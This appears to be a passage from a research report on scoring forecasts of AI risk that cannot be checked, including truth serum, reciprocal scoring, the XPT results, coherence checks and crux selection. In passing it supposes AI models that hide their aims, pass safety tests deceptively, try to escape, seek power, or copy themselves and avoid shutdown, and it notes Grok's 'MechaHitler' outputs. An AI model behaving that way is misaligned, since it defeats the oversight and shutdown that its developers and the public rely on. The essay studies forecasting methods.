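Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, removes the need for the organiser to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted:

points for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

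The average is a geometric mean. The method relies on the fact that a person's own evidence should affect what they expect others to have seen. In the example above, reviewers who find a warning sign predict that 40% of the others will find one, and those who don't predict 15%. If the model has a hidden aim and many people review it, 60% will find a sign, but the average prediction will be about 27%. Reporting "warning sign" then earns ln(0.60/0.27), or about 0.8 points, and reporting "clean" loses about 0.5. A reviewer who has found a sign doesn't know whether the model has a hidden aim, but expects to gain 0.28 points by reporting the sign and to lose 0.29 by hiding it.

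Prelec's method requires many respondents who start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which the method made people more honest in online surveys, but an honest answer can still be wrong.

Prelec and colleagues later used the same idea to find correct answers that most people reject. Many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that this mistake is common, so they expect to be in a minority. Harrisburg therefore gets more votes than people predicted, so the method picks it. Peer methods can thus favour a correct minority, but only if that minority also knows how other people think.

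### A stand-in for the truth

Another approach is to replace the missing outcome with a guess that is sometimes wrong, and then correct the scores for its errors. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) sets out how to do this when the error rates are known. Let e₀ be the chance that the stand-in is "yes" when the truth is "no", and e₁ the chance that it is "no" when the truth is "yes". If S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) are the ordinary Brier scores of a forecast p when the answer is yes and no, the corrected scores are

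stand-in "yes": [(1 − e₀) S(p, 1) − e₁ S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

stand-in "no": [(1 − e₁) S(p, 0) − e₀ S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

For example, a forecast of 80% has an ordinary Brier score of 0.04 if the true answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. With e₀ at 10% and e₁ at 30%, its corrected score is −0.26 when the stand-in is "yes" and 0.74 when it is "no". If the true answer is yes, the stand-in agrees 70% of the time, so the corrected score averages 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04, the same as if the organiser had known the truth. A single corrected score can be far from the true score, but the average over many questions approaches the true average.

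The organiser can build the stand-in from the participants' own forecasts and estimate its error rates from patterns across many questions. In a simple case where each person is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently, any two people will agree on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²). An organiser who sees 68% agreement can work backwards to 80% accuracy by assuming that people are right more often than wrong. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) also describes a variant, proxy scoring, in which the stand-in is the crowd's average forecast, moved further away from 50%.

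Liu and colleagues used surrogate scores in SCORE, a programme in which people forecast whether social science findings would replicate. Replications take about a year, but the team used the scores to award prizes every month, and participation then rose. The team also used the scores to weight each person's survey answers. The weighted answers correlated strongly with prices in the team's prediction market, but this is only weak evidence of accuracy, since both came from crowds judging the same papers.

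The method fails if people make the same mistakes. Suppose the organiser still believes that the stand-in misses 30% of true claims, but a shared blind spot makes it miss 90%. Someone who gives a true claim 80% will average 0.64, and someone who gives it 20% will average 0.04, which is exactly the reverse of the scores they should get. Shared mistakes also make people agree more often, which leads the organiser to overestimate their accuracy.

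An organiser that can afford to check a few answers doesn't need a stand-in for the truth. Liu and colleagues describe a market in which every claim has, for example, a 5% chance of a real replication. Traders earn nothing on claims that nobody checks and 20 times the usual amount on the others, so they have a reason to be accurate about all of them. An AI developer could use this method to score forecasts about its safeguards when audits are expensive, but not forecasts of extinction, which no audit can check.

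### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a prediction market that needs no outcome at all. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, add what they know and report a new probability. After each report the market closes with a fixed probability, such as 5%, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and each earlier forecaster earns the amount by which their report improved on the previous one. If a forecaster moves the market from 10% to 20% and it closes at 30%, they earn

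0.3 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.13

If it drifts back to 10% before closing, they lose about 0.04. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because too few people come after them to correct a misleading report.

The final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth because the person who makes it has seen all the others. If everybody repeats the opening price, nobody improves on anyone else's forecast and those payments are all zero, so the trick that worked for the two reviewers fails here. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if the forecasters are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and have evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed.

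People who forecast AI risk often have the same evidence, because they read the same papers and posts. Suppose ten forecasters in a prediction market have read one post that justifies doubling the odds of a disaster, and each mistakes the others' reports for new evidence. The market would then go from 10% to over 99% because of a single post. The market also can't produce information that no forecaster has, and that may include whether a model is hiding its aims.

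### How reciprocal scoring works

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser recruits forecasters with excellent records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Karger and colleagues developed it for questions that will resolve too late or never. They expect skilled forecasters to reason that the other team will work hard and get close to the truth, so the best way to predict its answer is to look for the truth too.

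They illustrate the problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick internet search, or 500 million after serious modelling. The forecasters win a large prize only if all three give the same number. If Bob and Charlie say 0, Anna should say 0 as well. The same is true of the other two answers, so agreeing on any of the three numbers is an equilibrium. The organiser doesn't know the answer, so can't tell which equilibrium the forecasters have reached.

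Now suppose that Anna always does the serious modelling, whatever the others do. Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does this, but they don't need to know who. If they give a lazy answer, they are certain to win nothing, so they do the modelling too as long as the prize is worth the effort, which leaves 500 million as the only equilibrium.

The example also assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same number. This seems false for AI risk. The XPT superforecasters and AI experts spent months on the question, and their estimates were still far apart.

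Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. The true value is θ, a forecaster reports f, and the average of everyone's reports is f̄. The forecaster tries to maximise

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for being close to the others, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. More effort gives the forecaster a more precise estimate of θ. If everyone's estimate is unbiased, a forecaster's own estimate is also their best guess at the average report, so they should report it. A larger prize makes extra effort worthwhile, because a more precise estimate is likely to be closer to the others' estimates as well as to the truth.

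### Two studies of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,479 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned people to three groups. They told one group that the five people with the best Brier scores would win $100 each. The second group competed for the same prizes by trying to get as close as possible to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, a control group, the winners were chosen by lottery. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers, 1,284 remained. They also gave the survey to 17 superforecasters.

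| Group | People | Error of middle forecast | Error of full range | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The figures are median errors, so lower is better. Zero is the control group's average error, which a few very inaccurate forecasts raised. On the main measure, the reciprocal group was almost exactly as accurate as the Brier group, and both were clearly more accurate than the control group. When the researchers scored the whole range of values that people gave, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03).

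This is good evidence that people work harder and do better when they expect to be scored, even against other people's answers. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of score are equally good, because the margin of error on their difference in the main measure is roughly 0.14, which is large compared with the 0.19 benefit of Brier scoring over the lottery.

The study also provides little evidence about questions on which the panel might be wrong. Participants had links to past data, and the answers were due in less than four weeks, so predicting the panel and predicting the truth were nearly the same task. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the median forecast was about 122,000 in the group trying to match the superforecasters and 118,000 in the group trying to predict the truth. The superforecasters' median was 75,000. People in both groups seem to have given their best guess at the truth.

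The second study, in August 2020, applied the method to questions that can never be resolved. Two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many would die if the government immediately introduced each of 11 policies or two combinations of them. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 that year, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save the fewest.

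Later research supported some of these rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest this may be because the order in their question was stricter than most real American ones.

The forecasts of total deaths resolved, and they were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. The combined median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. These forecasters had excellent records and a financial reason to think carefully about one another's views, yet the method did not reveal that they were collectively wrong.

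In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average, which suggests that some were tempted to follow the crowd.

### What the XPT found

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and they were scored on their predictions of others' answers. The organisers reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the people who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source they were asked about. Hadshar gives the figures for AI, comparing each whole group with the top fifth of its members by reciprocal score.

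| Group | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | AI causes extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (30, or 29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| Best-scoring AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who understand others' views are also better at forecasting AI, these results are a reason to trust the lower estimates. Hadshar says there is some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-range questions, but not enough to know whether this holds over decades. The experts' result is also fragile, because the median of five people is one person's forecast.

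The pattern could also have appeared even if the forecasters who gave low probabilities knew no more about AI than the others. People often assume that others think as they do. An expert who makes this assumption and puts extinction at 0.4% will predict the superforecasters almost perfectly, while one who puts it at 20% will badly overestimate both groups. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters belong to a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

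*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Their own forecasts were extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. The researchers think this fits a tendency to look for confirming evidence when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. They may be right, but we would expect the same pattern if the worried participants believed that AI would become dangerous only after several more decades of progress. Their mistake about other participants doesn't show that they were wrong about AI, but it does show that they were unlike the voters who know that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital, since those voters expect to be outnumbered.

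### Can these methods expose a shared error?

The main objection to all these methods is that they reward people for predicting the consensus, which may be wrong. In the model of reciprocal scoring, suppose everyone's information is off by the same amount, b. Every forecast and the average then move by b, so the distance between them, f − f̄, stays the same, and everyone gets the same score as they would without the shared error.

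Suppose one forecaster discovers the error and expects nobody else to notice it. In the model, her best report corrects only α/(α + π) of it. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she will correct a tenth of the error.

Karger and colleagues reply that a large enough team is unlikely to miss useful information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who has read the article should therefore assume that the other team will take it into account. This works for public information, but some of the most important evidence about AI is confidential. If each outsider has only a 0.1% chance of learning it, a team of 50 will miss it 95% of the time.

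The calculation also assumes that the information will persuade people who find it, but the XPT participants had four months to share their arguments and hardly persuaded each other. Someone with a correct but unpopular argument about AI can be sure the other team has heard it and still expect most of them to reject it.

The other team may be biased, but Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters with strong records have been well calibrated on many kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts in that tournament both underestimated how fast AI would progress. Reciprocal scoring would not have penalised anyone for sharing that error. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues say that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.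 They recommend trusting reciprocal scores only where the scores reduce noise or bias, or help predict things that can be checked. They also suggest having each team guess where the other thinks forecasters are most likely to be surprised, which could draw attention to a blind spot that some people already suspect.

The replies about cheating and laziness are more convincing. Organisers of AI risk forecasts can also keep team membership secret, add more teams, make people contribute to discussions and give prizes for well-argued reasons. But Karger and colleagues say it is crucial that forecasters can't know the other team's views in advance, and the XPT's medians are now public. Anyone in a similar tournament could copy 0.38% and probably do well, just as Bob could find 100 million with a quick search.

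None of these measures deals with disagreement between experts. If the organiser pays people to match superforecasters, the forecast that earns the most for extinction by 2100 is around 0.38%. If it pays them to match AI experts, that forecast is around 3%. The organiser has to decide which group to trust before the scoring starts, although the scores were supposed to help with that decision.

When groups disagree, the method still has a more modest use, which is to test whether forecasters understand the views they reject. Karger and colleagues mention a study that identified four schools of thought about China and proposed looking for forecasters who could predict what members of each school would say. The XPT did something similar by asking participants to predict both groups' answers. An AI developer would find it useful to know whether the people who wrote a risk assessment could predict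 what its strongest critics would say.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

An organiser can also test a forecaster without knowing the outcome or consulting other people. Probabilities have to obey certain rules, so the organiser can ask several related questions and check whether the answers are coherent, meaning they could all be true together. As an example of incoherence, Karger and colleagues describe someone who thinks war is less likely in the next three years than in any one of those years. They think such checks are especially valuable for extreme events, where there are few results to score and even careful people can be erratic.

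Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of human-level AI by 2070 at 50%, the chance that it leads to extinction if it arrives at 6%, and the chance that both happen at 1%. The last figure should be 50% × 6%, or 3%. If the forecaster is willing to bet at these odds, a trader can make money from them whatever happens:

- The trader sells the forecaster, for $6, a ticket that pays $100 if human-level AI arrives and causes extinction. If the AI doesn't arrive, the trader refunds the $6.
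- The trader buys from the forecaster, for $1, a ticket that pays $100 if both things happen.
- The trader buys from the forecaster, for $3, a ticket that pays $6 if human-level AI doesn't arrive.

The trader starts with $6 − $1 − $3 = $2. If both events happen, the two $100 payments cancel out. If the AI doesn't arrive, the $6 ticket covers the refund, and if it arrives harmlessly, nobody pays anything. The trader always keeps the $2. (Nobody would collect after extinction, but the numbers are just as inconsistent for a disaster that people survive.)

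*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses the same idea to test AI models that make forecasts. It measures how much a trader could gain for certain by replacing a model's forecasts with coherent ones. With log scores, the trader's best replacement for 50%, 6% and 1% is about 49.3%, 3.5% and 1.7%, which gains about 0.005 nats in every possible outcome. This measure is available immediately, even for questions about the distant future. The paper also found that models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores on questions that had resolved. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but the link might weaken if developers trained models to be consistent, because a model could learn consistency without learning anything about the world.

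Coherence checks can also help separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Karger and colleagues suggest describing a $10 billion asteroid-monitoring programme to forecasters twice, once as existing spending and once as a new proposal. The programme would save the same number of lives either way, so a team that ranks it higher as existing spending is probably giving weight to something other than lives saved.

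To test whether forecasts are consistent, the organiser must use questions that match exactly and should check each person separately. For example, the superforecasters who answered the XPT's follow-up survey gave median probabilities of 1% for extinction if human-level AI arrives by 2070 and 0.225% for extinction without that condition. Someone who held both views could consistently give human-level AI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070. But the two questions defined extinction differently, so a higher estimate wouldn't prove a contradiction. Medians can also be inconsistent when each person's forecasts are consistent. Suppose three people estimate the probability that AI arrives, that disaster follows if it does, and that both happen. The first gives 10%, 50% and 5%; the second gives 50%, 10% and 5%; and the third gives 50%, 50% and 25%. Each person's estimates are consistent, but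 the medians are 50%, 50% and 5%, and the first two imply 25% for the third.

Passing the check is much less informative than failing it. A forecaster who says 50%, 6% and 3% is coherent, and so is one who says 50%, 0.06% and 0.03%, but their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 100. Anyone can pass by choosing the first two numbers at random and multiplying them to get the third. An AI developer's risk assessment could also pass by giving a probability for every step of its argument and multiplying correctly, even if it relied throughout on a test that deceptive models can pass.

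## Track records and short-run questions

A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, so anyone choosing between forecasters will want to know how they did on earlier questions. People usually infer that forecasters who were right about resolved questions deserve more trust on unresolved ones. This works only if some forecasters are reliably better than others on short-run questions and the same ability helps with long-run ones. To investigate this, the XPT's organisers asked the same people about events due within a few years and about extinction by 2100.

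### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

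The two groups did differ on AI. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
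| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended largely on one development, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. Counted as a single surprise, they are only about 2.5 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the four were independent, that ratio would be about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts.

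Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, a difference that an overall score hides.

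The organisers also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

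The success of the no-change rule is a problem for anyone who wants to trust forecasters on their record alone, because the rule would never predict an extinction. A forecaster who tends to expect little change could score well in the same way, and we couldn't tell from the score whether they could recognise that something unprecedented was coming.

### What a null result from 38 questions means

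The organisers then checked whether participants' accuracy correlated with their views about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. By contrast, the participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk.

The result is evidence against the claim that good forecasters in the XPT were more worried about risk than the others, or less worried. If all 169 participants were included, the margin of error on each correlation would be about ±0.15, so a strong relationship between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk would probably have shown up.

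The study could easily have missed a moderate relationship between skill and low estimates of risk, because a score on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but skill accounts for only a tenth of the variation in people's scores. The correlation between scores and low estimates would then be just under 0.1, and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it about three times in four. The participants were also alike in ability, since most had been chosen for their track records or expertise, and this makes a relationship with ability harder to detect.

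A correlation can miss some patterns. If the best forecasters all put the risk of extinction at 2%, while the weaker ones split evenly between 0.2% and 20%, the rank correlation between people's scores and their risk estimates would be zero. Yet the best forecasters would agree with one another, and a reader might reasonably take their 2% seriously.

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts nine to one. This would be evidence that the experts understood the speed of AI progress better, but they could still be wrong about the danger.

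### Predicting AI and predicting what it will do to us

A forecast of extinction from AI combines a judgement about what AI will be able to do with a judgement about what will happen as a result. Most of the disagreement in the XPT was about what will happen as a result. The experts' median probability of extinction was about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when the organisers asked participants to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. Most of the gap would therefore remain even if we knew who was better at predicting capabilities.

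Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They were also close on a benchmark of machine-learning research, but they underestimated the best score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points.

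The forecasters did less well on questions about AI's effects. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", and it did. That last question was the closest to one about catastrophe, but its answer was OpenAI's own rating. Forecasters who got it right had predicted another risk assessment, which could itself be wrong.

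Half the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and the other half expected this later. The two groups were about equally accurate. According to Epoch AI, this isn't surprising, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they reveal little about how soon AI will replace human workers. The same is true of danger. Two people may agree that a model will solve 80% of the problems on a coding test next year and disagree completely about whether it would try to escape.

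### How other forecasts of AI have done

The mistakes in the XPT were part of a longer pattern. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions about AI from Metaculus, a forecasting website. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved. The site's combined forecasts were only narrowly better than chance. They underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They were no less accurate when looking about two years ahead than when looking less than a year ahead. This gives slight support for using a short-run track record to judge longer-run forecasts, though two years is far shorter than the 78 years covered by the XPT's longest forecasts.

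Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of those problems.

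A person who always predicts rapid progress will do well whenever progress is rapid, even if they don't understand the reasons for it. The heads of AI companies do best on this record, but that alone is not enough reason to trust them most. Todd also finds that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment and economic output by now, so the people who underestimated progress in capabilities did not underestimate everything.

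Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) provide a more detailed test in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They later explained that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Many of their predictions are specific enough to check, and their organisation has graded them several times.

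The first grading, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that the quantities in the scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Counting every prediction equally raises the average to 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. By one estimate, coding progressed at 0.66 times the pace on the group's original graph, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind the graph.

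By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a large contribution had been below 4% in even the most aggressive of their own models. Within one year, the group had found its forecasts too fast and then too slow.

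Outsiders have checked the scenario too. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from forecasters who had worked on the original timelines and had thought the scenario farfetched. After a year, they found many of its details uncomfortably close to events, but moved their median date for a superhuman coder only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031. Another review, *AI 2027 tracker*, counted 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. If we leave out nine that nobody could test yet and 13 that it classed as "emerging", the share rises to 87%.

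This is a good record for such a specific forecast, and it should make us take the authors' views about the speed of AI progress more seriously. It provides much less evidence about whether superhuman AI would be dangerous. The graded predictions cover the period before the scenario splits into two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. One early prediction did concern models' behaviour, namely that in 2025 AI products would no longer produce disturbing incidents like those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. Then the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project couldn't decide whether this refuted the prediction, because users had provoked some of the behaviour but not all of it.

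### Forecasters with thousands of answers

AI systems can answer far more questions than people can, so their records are much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet. It takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and generates others from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, scored better than the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which tend to need more judgement.

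The comparison is indirect. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions that they never answered. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written before the July result, adds that many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. It also argues that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance. These are fair points, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has a reason to emphasise the test's weaknesses.

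A more direct comparison gave a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the humans had won by about 20 points. The people and the AI systems answered the same new questions, so the objection about a comparison frozen in 2024 doesn't apply.

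A long record reduces the effect of luck on a forecaster's average score. If the questions are equally varied and independent, the margin of error after 3,800 questions is about a tenth of what it is after 38. But if skill at predicting next month has little to do with skill at predicting 2100, a longer record of next-month predictions won't help us much in judging a forecast about 2100.

Forecasting skill seems to weaken on other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Leading human and AI forecasters also gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, a few months before it did. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts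 Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four human forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

AI forecasters have a large advantage in that researchers can measure how their skill declines as the questions change. Alexander describes the institute's work with Freeciv, a computer strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed. This gives them the right answer to a question about cause and effect, which they can almost never get from history. They can then compare how well the same system does on ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. It is unclear how much the results apply to the real world, but researchers can at least measure how well skill on one type of question transfers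 to another.

An AI forecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100 would also not be independent of human estimates, because these systems learn from human writing and can look up the XPT's medians.

### Choosing questions that matter

Track records often consist of questions chosen because they were easy to resolve. Another approach is to start with the long-run question and look for short-run questions whose answers should change people's minds about it. Forecasters call these short-run questions cruxes.

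In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find cruxes for extinction from AI by 2100. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters, in interviews, for a forecast of extinction and for events that would change it substantially. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had happened. This produces a tree in which each branch leads to a new estimate of the risk. The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters how likely a "yes" was for each, and what probability they would give extinction after a "yes" or a "no".

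For a forecaster's answers to be coherent, their current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would give after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely each answer is. If they expected the answer to raise their estimate on average, they should raise it now. They can still expect the estimate to move, and the larger the expected movement, the more informative the question. McCaslin and colleagues call this the value of information, and express it as a percentage of the most that any question could provide, which is what the forecaster would gain by learning whether extinction will happen.

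Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 3% and thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system will cause a serious disaster by 2030. The forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 12% after a disaster and lower it to 2% without one. These estimates are consistent with the original 3%, because 10% × 12% + 90% × 2% = 3%. One way to value learning whether the disaster happens is by how much it should improve the forecaster's log score on extinction. The expected improvement is about 0.0098 nats, or about 7% of the 0.135 nats expected from learning the answer to the extinction question itself. With the Brier score, the figure would be 3%, so researchers can compare these percentages only if they use the same scoring rule.

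An event that would raise the forecast to 50% but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening scores less than 0.1% on the same measure. Dramatic events are therefore often poor cruxes, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn nothing from them.

| Five most informative questions | Resolves by | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | 2050 | 6.34% |
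| Do AI systems deprive many people in a country of assets, votes or free movement? | 2030 | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning produce? | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Do developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, at a cost of over $5 million? | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Does it become feasible to make pathogens that could cause extinction? | 2030 | 1.37% |

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones, the best of which scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This shows that choosing questions for relevance helps a great deal, but the best 2030 question in the table was still worth less than 4% of the maximum.

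The figures come from only eight people, who answered quickly and had to imagine how they would react to events that most of them thought unlikely. The figures also measure what forecasters expect to think, which may differ from what the evidence should make them think. For example, someone who will never change their mind about AI would give every question a value of zero. McCaslin and colleagues plan to start checking in 2030 whether people change their forecasts as they said they would.

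An AI developer could use the same idea before testing a model, by writing down how it would rate the risk after each possible result. If it would rate the risk "low" whether the model passed or failed, the test can't be a reason for the rating.

### A search for cruxes by people who disagreed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

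For eight weeks, the worried participants and the sceptics read background material, argued online and in video calls, made forecasts and proposed cruxes, usually ones that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said the project's arguments were not what had changed their forecasts.

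Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain their disagreement. However, a reader of the report pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's opening claim, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

The search for cruxes was also disappointing. The median pair of opponents had forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart, and resolving one of the best cruxes by 2030 would be expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said a real demonstration would affect them more than theoretical arguments had, and the worried participants said they would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one.

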